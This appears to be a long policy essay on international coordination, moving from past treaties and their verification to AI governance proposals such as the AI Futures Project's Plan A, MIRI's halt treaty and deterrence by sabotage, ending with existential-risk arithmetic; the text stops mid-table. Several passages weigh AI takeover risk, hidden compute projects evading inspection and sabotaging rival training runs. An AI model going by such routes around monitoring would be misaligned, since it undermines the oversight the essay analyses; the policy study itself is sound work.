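The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Defectors later revealed the truth, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

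According to one of the defectors, Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too. If so, the lack of inspections both hid the programme and helped its managers justify it. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and feared that they would expose its companies' commercial secrets. A ban on biological weapons is difficult to verify because the same equipment can make vaccines.

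The convention still has some value. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that it already provides a legal basis for requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and that states would only need to clarify that the duty applies. But according to the paper, even this is likely to be difficult in today's political climate, and any country without rules could become a safe haven for unregulated sellers.

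### Smallpox and the ozone layer

The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox while some of its scientists were turning the virus into a weapon. It proposed a global campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. From 1967 an American, Donald Henderson, led an intensified effort at the World Health Organization (WHO). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. International commissions then checked countries' records and searched for hidden cases, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

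No large state had much reason to stay out of the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Rich countries would save the cost of vaccination and border controls, and poorer countries would stop losing lives. Nobody gained an advantage over a rival by keeping the disease in circulation, but a state could gain one by keeping the virus in a laboratory. Eradication made the virus more valuable as a weapon, because populations became more vulnerable to it as countries stopped vaccinating.

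The Montreal Protocol came closer to requiring a real sacrifice. In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Parties had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside. China and India stayed out at first because they wanted cheap refrigeration and had done little to damage the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

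Parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project reported a forecast that the ozone layer would fully recover by the middle of the century.

The protocol also survived a serious violation. Production of CFC-11 was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Investigators found foam manufacturers there using the chemical because it was cheap. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

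Companies seem to have been responsible, so the Chinese government could end the violation without giving up any policy of its own. The violation also took about six years to discover. That delay postponed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but a similar delay might be fatal if a single secret project could cause a catastrophe.

### An agreement without the United States

The newest treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, is a response to Covid. WHO members adopted it on 20 May 2025, but no country can sign it until members also adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

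Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. At their September meeting, they still disagreed about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Two more weeks of talks in November ended without a final text, and the target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) attributes the deadlock to the conflicting interests of developing countries, the United States and rich European countries.

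The United States has stayed out of more than this agreement. It says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, and it has rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on health emergencies. Both points come from *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The other members have kept negotiating, so the American refusal has not been a veto. But several of the largest drug companies are American, and if they stay out, the WHO will have less to distribute.

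The agreement requires far less of states than arms control does. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination mandates, and it mainly covers preparation and the sharing of information and medicines. Even if every state signed it, it would do little to stop a government from secretly engineering a pathogen, though it might help the rest of the world respond.

### What studies of many treaties find

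A list of seven cases can supply examples for either side. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a broader test, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman, who led the work for ten years, says in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results.

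Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some were associated with worse outcomes. Child labour, for example, tended to increase after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

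Of four design features, only enforcement was associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or similar body can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by only a few countries also seemed to do better, and Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that small groups may be more like-minded or feel more accountable. He also reports that effects were larger soon after signing than years later, so the attention around negotiations may matter more than the law itself.

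This weakens the hope that a signed treaty will restrain states, but it does not show that security treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. Their review also excluded bilateral treaties, including the main American agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia. No statistical study can count the nuclear wars that a treaty prevented.

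Studies disagree on whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty has reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. It calls a 2016 study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the most credible. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. The annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

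The ratio of nearly six to one is probably more informative than either number. If an ordinary country had a 6.65 per cent chance of starting a bomb programme each year, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of starting one within twenty years, but far fewer than 75 per cent of countries have ever tried.

### Why selection matters

Even the ratio may mislead, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 countries never want a bomb and 20 do. Of those 20, 40 per cent pursue one whether or not they have joined the treaty, so the treaty has no effect at all. If most of the uninterested countries join and most of the interested ones stay out, the figures look like this:

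| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that never want a bomb | 75 | 5 |
| Countries that want one | 5 | 15 |
| Countries that pursue one | 2 | 6 |
| Share that pursue one | 2.5% | 30% |

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are twelve times less likely to pursue a bomb, but this could be true even if the treaty changed nobody's behaviour, because countries that don't want a bomb are more likely to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to remove this selection effect by comparing similar countries, but a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so the comparison may miss some differences. The study's checks suggest that these differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

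Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Governments tend to negotiate about problems that are serious or getting worse, so poor results after a treaty may reflect the problem it addresses. In the finding on enforcement, selection can make penalties look more effective than they are. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties would do better even if nobody ever applied them. Another reason for caution, from Barrett's model, is that broad agreements may be easy to keep because they require little of governments.

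Case histories provide evidence that the statistics lack. CSIS describes a government that regrets the treaty it inherited from its predecessors. To build a bomb, that government would have to expel the inspectors, which would reveal its plans to every country that might punish or attack it. In such a case, the treaty constrains a state that wants to leave, even though leaving is legal.

### When rivals have cooperated

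Rivals have cooperated most easily when each expected to gain without having to trust the other much. Both superpowers benefited from ending smallpox and from limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. The United States also expected the health benefits of protecting the ozone layer to be worth many times the cost, and its largest CFC producer was already developing substitutes.

Where states had to limit their own weapons, rough equality helped, because a limit on roughly equal arsenals does not keep either side behind. The Soviet Union rejected controls in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, but accepted limits in 1972, when it had largely caught up.

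States have also shaped agreements around what they could check. Disagreements over inspections had blocked a ban on nuclear tests for years. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. France and China refused to join, and both tested in the atmosphere later in the decade, but fallout still dropped sharply because the superpowers had caused most of it. However, the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued to develop new weapons.

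A simple rule shows how detection and punishment work together. Suppose a secret violation is worth g a year to the cheat, and other states have a chance q of discovering it each year. Discovery takes 1/q years on average, so the cheat gains about g/q before anyone responds. If the response then costs it L, cheating pays when

g/q > L

If a violation has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, it lasts 20 years on average, so the punishment must outweigh 20 years of gains to deter it. If inspections raise the chance to 25 per cent, the punishment only has to outweigh four years of gains. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a low chance of being discovered, and the punishment would probably have been small as well. The foam manufacturers also had a fairly low chance of being caught, but they gained so little from cheating that ordinary law enforcement could stop them.

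The rule no longer helps if a state that cheats can win outright before anyone discovers the violation. Other states can then no longer punish it, so L falls to zero and the state gains by cheating, even if inspectors are certain to catch it later.

### Has a great power ever given up a decisive advantage?

None of the agreements that succeeded required a great power to give up something that would have let it dominate its rivals. The nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both superpowers could still destroy each other after every arms cut. When the United States gave up biological weapons, it had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones had little military use. A sceptic can fairly say that success with CFCs is weak evidence of whether a state would give up superintelligence.

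The ABM Treaty of 1972 comes closest to a counterexample. A country with a working national missile defence could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. Such a defence might have been decisive, and the United States was thought to have better technology than the Soviet Union. Yet the two countries limited themselves to two small defensive sites each, later reduced to one. They did so partly because defences looked expensive and easy to overwhelm with more missiles, which each expected the other to build. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

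An older case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had the industry to build a larger battle fleet than any rival, but it accepted equality with Britain and a five-to-three ratio in its favor with Japan. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships. But Congress was reluctant to pay for a naval race, so the lead the United States gave up was partly hypothetical. Japan announced in 1934 that it would end the treaty, and by the end of 1936 its limits had lapsed for all five members.

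In both cases a government gave up an advantage that it might never have obtained. The Baruch Plan is the only case here in which a state offered to surrender a decisive advantage that it already had, and it would have done so only after its rival had submitted to inspection. The plan's failure supports the sceptics, but it was a single negotiation, held before satellites existed and before the two sides had any experience of inspecting each other.

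How well these precedents fit superintelligence depends on what governments expect it to do. If they think the winner of the race will control it, they are bargaining over something like the American nuclear monopoly of 1946, and the record gives little reason for hope. If they think the winner will probably lose control, restraint is a much smaller sacrifice, as in the assurance game of Roussel and colleagues. Their position is closer to that of the superpowers in 1972, which gave up national missile defences that neither expected would keep it safe.

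## Could a US-China agreement hold down the risk from AI?

Past treaties give little reason to expect a great power to give up a technology that it thinks will let it dominate its rivals. But an agreement on AI would start with an advantage, because few states can build the most advanced systems, and the equipment needed to build them is bulky, expensive and made in a handful of places. As long as that is true, the United States and China might be able to hold down the risk for everyone.

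### Why two states might be enough

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a paper by the United Nations' scientific advisers, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, partly because it is essential to developing frontier AI. Governments could control where the hardware goes, or change its design so that inspectors can see how its owners use it.

Few companies make this hardware because it is very hard to make. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China among the few firms that can design AI chips. The few factories that can produce them include TSMC's in Taiwan, Intel's in the United States and SMIC's in China. Most of the chips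 end up in giant data centres, because training works best when the chips are close together. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide.

If the United States and China let chips go only to data centres that accept inspection, a third state could refuse to sign, but it would get no new chips and its old ones would gradually wear out. The two governments would not have to persuade or pay that state. They could not limit carbon emissions this way, because any country can burn its own coal.

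Describing this as an agreement between two states is a simplification, because the Dutch and Taiwanese governments would also have to cooperate. Alexander calls the other suppliers client states on very short leashes, which probably exaggerates the two powers' control over them.

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed proposal for such a deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It presents Plan A, as Daniel Kokotajlo's team calls it, through a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and other governments follow their own interests. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum lists Ryan Greenblatt among the six authors, so his estimate of 7 per cent for takeover under strong cooperation and Kokotajlo's 15 per cent for catastrophe under Plan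 A are less independent than they look.

The deal has six main parts:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. They order the designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each country sends inspectors to make sure that this happens.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too big to miss, and sales records help to trace the others.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the other side may audit. Auditors install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready.
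4. AI companies publish their algorithms. A company then gains less from racing to find a better method, and experts everywhere can see what is coming. Governments decide together which methods are too dangerous to use.
5. Both countries observe the same limit on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same time. Progress comes mostly from adding chips, not from better algorithms. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these to work on alignment inside guarded data centres.
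6. Each country can destroy the other's computing capacity. Nearly all American data centres stand in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's stand in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the other side. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction.

Other countries join later and accept the same rules in return for data centres on their own territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth AI produces.

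Plan A aims for an agreement that each side could sign even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could. In Roussel and colleagues' assurance game, a state pauses only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. Plan A tries to provide that confidence through inspection, since the two governments are unlikely to trust each other.

### How much cheating and breakdown the authors expect

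Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that governments would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips under the deal. The plan assumes that a rival would hide the other 1.5 per cent and use it to build dangerous AI. Its authors also modelled a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal, against an American government that carried out the plan competently. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes their estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They put the chance that the true share lies in that range at 80 per cent.

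The paper estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It puts the chance that such a project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal itself dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50 per cent.

The paper's estimates make open failure of the deal a much greater concern than a successful secret project. If the 10 per cent chance of such a project succeeding applies to a world where the deal holds, the chance that the deal lasts until 2040 and no secret project succeeds is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of breakdown over the ten years from 2030 corresponds to about 6.7 per cent a year.

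These estimates come from the authors' own models, and nobody has searched for AI chips on this scale. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. Secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate AI research, because a hidden group would already have very capable systems.

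The equipment for auditing data centres also needs far more work. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met for several days to agree on what to build and which problems to solve first. The participants included independent researchers and people from companies, universities and think tanks. The US and China would have to rely on equipment from this small field for their security.

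### A full halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, want to stop much earlier than Plan A would. In November 2025 they published *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a draft treaty. Like Plan A, the agreement depends on tracking chips.

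Under this agreement, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model. By common estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The agreement would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could go on using existing AI systems. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, and the agreement sets no date for that.

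The two plans have different weaknesses. Under Plan A, millions of AI systems as capable as top experts exist for years, and the safeguards on them have to work the whole time. The MIRI agreement avoids that danger but gives up the help those systems might provide with alignment. It also requires governments to ban a kind of research, which inspectors can't count the way they can count chips.

### Deterrence without a treaty

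Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a way to restrain a state that signs no agreement. If a government makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by quietly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing the data centre. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position. In its summary of the strategy, the Center for AI Safety lists two other parts: keeping AI that could serve as a weapon from spreading, and making more chips at home.

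The threat of sabotage weakens the sceptic's claim that other states are helpless against a holdout, because a state that expects to lose its data centres before it can win has much less reason to race.

But the rivals have to know when to strike, and there is no agreed sign that a training run has become a bid for dominance. A government that bombs a nuclear-armed state's data centre on a mistaken guess may start a war. The threat also encourages states to bury or scatter their data centres, which would make any later inspection harder. And because it restrains only a state that pulls ahead, two states that advanced at the same pace, each careful not to alarm the other, could still build an AI that neither could control.

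Plan A keeps the threat of destruction but adds inspections, which should make mistaken strikes less likely. Each state also agrees beforehand to leave its data centres exposed. That is a lot to ask of a government, and several objections to Plan A are based on this demand.

### Who settles a dispute?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each country would watch and threaten the other, but not how they would decide what to allow. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method because they can no longer test a system once and rely on the result, but Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they shout and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries.

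Treaties usually exist to replace that kind of bargaining with rules. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. Under Plan A, two governments that cannot agree have no option between complaining to each other and destroying each other's data centres. This gap may be hard to fill, since a tie-breaking rule that suited one government would tend not to suit the other, and neither would want to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

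One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would gladly adopt a better procedure, and might work on one later. In the meantime, open research and the threat of destruction would still be better than an unregulated race, even if governments had to handle each dispute without a set procedure.

That may well be true once the deal is in force, but it does not explain why a government would sign. The critic answered that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one, a rival able to cripple their economy. The rival might use that power for an unrelated purpose. For example, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips if it came to depend less on AI than the United States did. Governments can detect incoming missiles by radar, but they would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who might disagree. A workable version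 of Plan A probably needs at least an agreed list of violations and some smaller penalties, so that governments can respond to a minor breach.

### What China would want

Plan A predicts that China will join an agreement because it is losing the AI race. A state that expects to lose the race has less to give up by stopping it. Alexander notes that the Chinese government also shares American worries about the speed of change and would gain from what he calls an enforced tie.

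The critic doubts that China will see its position this way. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. China's leaders may not believe that eight months in one technology could decide the balance of power, even if it could. A rising power would need a strong reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements ever written.

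The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would want a deal more. In general, the side that is falling behind has more reason to stop the race. But both sides have to agree to a deal, so this makes one more likely only if the leader is also afraid enough. The leader could fear losing control of its own AI, which is a danger however far ahead it is.

Even if both governments were frightened of AI, they would have to agree on the balance of power that a deal would leave between them. Verification can show whether both sides are keeping to the terms, but only once they have agreed on them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with the concessions that Washington would find hardest to make. Chinese companies would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up. But if the deal preserved a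 decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment enforced by technology.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, shows how large the concession is. In the Plan A scenario, the United States begins with 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China with 8 per cent, and all other countries with 12. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45, so the American lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson fears that if the deal then collapsed, China could win the race that followed and come under a single dictator with power over the whole world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

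The changing shares of computing power also weaken the case that two states are enough. The United States and China have 88 per cent at the start but only 55 per cent by 2040. Plan A wins over other countries by giving them chips and algorithms, which could later make them dangerous holdouts.

The interests of particular groups within each country matter too. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement said the project had described the US president, Congress and company heads separately but had treated China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still reduce the power of the leaders who had to sign it. Another reader replied that those leaders would be in more danger if the United States won the race.

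### If training gets cheaper

Controlling chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. Algorithms improve every year, so developers can get the same result with less computing power. If somebody found a way to produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware, inspectors at giant data centres would be looking in the wrong places. Alexander accepts that deals that don't rely on trust become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous system.

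One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find such a method, and that Plan A makes matters worse by requiring companies to publish. He would restrict knowledge of advanced AI research, much as governments have done with radar and nuclear weapons. He would also station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

The project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, by giving companies less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy at once and by letting governments forbid the dangerous ones. It also warned that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly knew how to build superintelligence with few chips, either could build it without the other noticing. The agreement would then depend on both being too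 frightened to use the method, even in secret.

Publication could also speed up research, since scientists like to publish and learn from one another's work. A participant who had interviewed Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, said Dean found this point compelling and conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing of algorithmic progress. One critic imagines an American agency with 200 staff trying to find out whether an Indian company's training method has made AI slightly more dangerous. By the time it finds out, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He doubts that rules on algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

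Plan A's growing number of chips is a partial defence against leaks. Suppose a secret project starts with 1.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and can't get any more. If the legal total grows a hundredfold, the hidden share falls to 0.015 per cent. Even if the project copies every published algorithm, it can run far fewer AI systems than its rivals. This protects the rivals if the project needs to outcompete them, but gives little protection if a small system can become uncontrollable by itself.

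### Why a pause could make a later race faster

The extra chips are also the plan's most serious weakness. Plan A stops companies from starting an intelligence explosion but lets them keep building data centres. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then do the same work faster. Davidson compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

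Plan A's authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, the explosion therefore speeds up by

5^(log₁₀ C)

In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows how this growth would affect an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

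| When the deal fails | Computing power relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

A government that took three days to learn of a violation could still respond in time in 2033, but not in 2040. Companies would also have a store of published but forbidden algorithms that they could use immediately. Each government would know that its rival could win within days, which would give both a reason to break the deal first.

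Whether the deal is still worth having depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. If the chance of breakdown is 50 per cent, the deal lowers overall risk only when

risk after breakdown < 2 × risk with no deal − risk if the deal holds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal has an even chance of holding, and that the risk is 50 per cent with no deal and 10 per cent if the deal holds. Signing then lowers the expected risk unless the risk after a breakdown exceeds 90 per cent. If the risk is only 10 per cent with no deal and 2 per cent if the deal holds, signing raises the expected risk once the risk after a breakdown exceeds 18 per cent. Davidson similarly argues that somebody who is nearly certain of disaster can ignore the extra chips, but that they matter a great deal to somebody who expects no intelligence explosion without them.

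Plan A relies on the threat to destroy computing capacity to deter violations, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking, which is the aim. The same fear would keep both sides from destroying data centres, even after a violation. To prevent quick rebuilding, the wronged state would also have to destroy chip factories and the industries that robots had built. By the late 2030s, these would make up most of the physical economy in both countries.

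China would have a further reason not to punish American cheating. Each country keeps some chips in sealed storage that the threat does not cover, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If all the other chips were destroyed, the American advantage would return to ten to one, and China would lose most of its own gains. Adding more countries makes the agreement harder to enforce. If Europe reached the frontier and some of its data centres were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them when necessary.

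Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could decide whether to strike, since they would not hesitate for days. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

Davidson's main alternative is to stop building chips and factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal broke down, the existing hardware would limit how fast a race could go. But the easily understood systems that developers started with would be less powerful, and developers would probably move sooner to AI that reasons in a form people cannot read. Better algorithms, unlike chips, could also leak to secret projects. Davidson is unsure which course is safer, but would freeze hardware first because governments would find it much easier to build more later than to scrap valuable data centres that already existed.

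*Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version based on limiting computing power would address his concern and might be easier to enforce. Another reply is that speed may not be the main source of danger. If researchers had learned a great deal about alignment by 2035, a two-week intelligence explosion that year might be safer than a slower one in 2030. This is plausible, but developers would have little time to correct anything they had misunderstood.

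### A halt or a managed slowdown

Plan A proposes that AI keep advancing, partly on the expectation that the deal will not last. Alexander cites the end of New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. If governments spend the time arguing and then return to racing, they may have gained nothing. He would also rather not wait decades, because a hidden project would have more time to succeed, computers would get cheaper, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics would remain possible. Continued progress brings economic growth, which gives the public a stake in the deal, and capable AI systems that can work on the alignment problem.

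Supporters of a halt think a stricter agreement could last much longer. One of them asked the AI Futures Project why governments willing to sign Plan A would not also dismantle the chip industry. They could destroy a large share of the chips, the factories and their equipment, and disperse the engineers who know how it all works. If the agreement then collapsed, it might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would leave time to revive the agreement. He also expects the world to improve during a long pause. France and Germany were enemies a century ago, and in another century the great powers might get along as well as those two countries do now.

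The two sides differ most clearly over the yearly chance that an agreement breaks down. At the 6.7 per cent implied by the estimate for Plan A, an agreement has a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only about a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting thirty. At 1 per cent, its chance of lasting thirty years would be about 74 per cent. Supporters of a halt think the visible sacrifices it requires would prove how serious both governments were and make them less likely to cheat. Supporters of a slowdown expect an agreement with fewer benefits to lose public support sooner. No past treaty is a good test of either view, because none has required great powers to dismantle a leading industry.

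A halt would also make a hidden stock of chips more valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 chips would give a secret project little advantage under Plan A, where rivals have far more. In a world without a chip industry, the same project might be only a few years from superintelligence by 2040. The supporter of dismantling the chip industry replied that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, that spies would probably find the project (he puts the chance of discovery at over 70 per cent), and that countries which had just destroyed their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

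How long people want the pause to last also depends on how hard they think alignment is. If researchers can solve the problem in a decade with help from expert-level AI, a longer pause mainly adds years in which the agreement might fail. If those AI systems are too dangerous to use, or the problem takes generations, ten years is not enough and Plan A leads to superintelligence too soon. The project called a halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Another participant favours restricting chips heavily while letting algorithms advance, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases without governments having to ban the research altogether.

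## How long would coordination have to last?

An agreement on AI like Plan A would have to hold for about ten years, and a full halt perhaps for generations. Agreements on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would have to last indefinitely, because the knowledge of how to make such weapons and pathogens will not disappear. An agreement that lowers these risks only for this century does little for humanity's long-term prospects.

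### Surviving century after century

If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r)^n

The last column of the table covers about as long as our species has existed.

| Risk per century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 14% |
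| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

Even at a risk of 1 per cent a century, far below Ord's estimate of one in six, humanity would probably not last 100 centuries. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the present period of high risk can last only a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or fail to survive it.

The risk need not be the same in every century. If it started at 1 in 6 and halved each century, humanity would have about a 70 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. But if it fell from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7, then 1 in 8 and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries would be 5/(n + 5). That is 33 per cent after ten centuries and under 5 per cent after a hundred, and it approaches zero. Aird (2020) writes in *What is existential security?* that the yearly risk must either keep trending downwards or be extremely low and roughly stable. The slower decline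 shows that a downward trend is not enough by itself. Aird's shorter definition, a state in which the total risk across all time is low, rules out this slower decline.

### What Ord thinks would secure it

In *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay for the United Nations Development Programme, Ord (2022) compares reducing existential risk to dealing with fires. Humanity has to put out the fires already burning, such as the threat of nuclear war, and set up fire brigades and safety codes for future ones. He calls the chance of a long future the ultimate non-renewable resource, because nothing can restore what each dangerous year uses up.

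Ord thinks much of the answer has to come from international institutions. They would need excellent forecasters who could spot dangers early. They would also need the trust of the public and of leaders in many countries, and he suggests learning from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how to earn it. Because the burdens of avoiding risk fall unevenly, they would have to find arrangements that every nation could accept. Governments would have to give up some sovereignty and stay committed for generations. Ord admits that governments are not ready for this, but he notes that the United Nations emerged from a world war and thinks new crises could change minds quickly.

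As evidence that such a commitment can last, he points to some national constitutions that have constrained governments for hundreds of years. This is only partly reassuring, because most countries have replaced their constitutions much sooner, and the American one, in force since 1789, did not prevent a civil war. A treaty between great powers also lacks the courts and police that enforce a constitution. According to the website that reposted the essay as *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, elites probably cannot create the necessary trust, which has to grow from local communities.

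### Thorstad's objection

Some philosophers hold that reducing existential risk now is astronomically valuable, because so many people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this view is hard to reconcile with the belief that the risk is high.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus the expected value of all later ones, which together come to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

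f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether that risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. An institution that removed all risk for five centuries and then collapsed would add five centuries. Even an institution that cut the risk from 20 per cent to 2 per cent in every future century would add only 45 centuries.

Reducing risk could be worth much more if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when the risk is high but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent to 18. That value depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk is afterwards.

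| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
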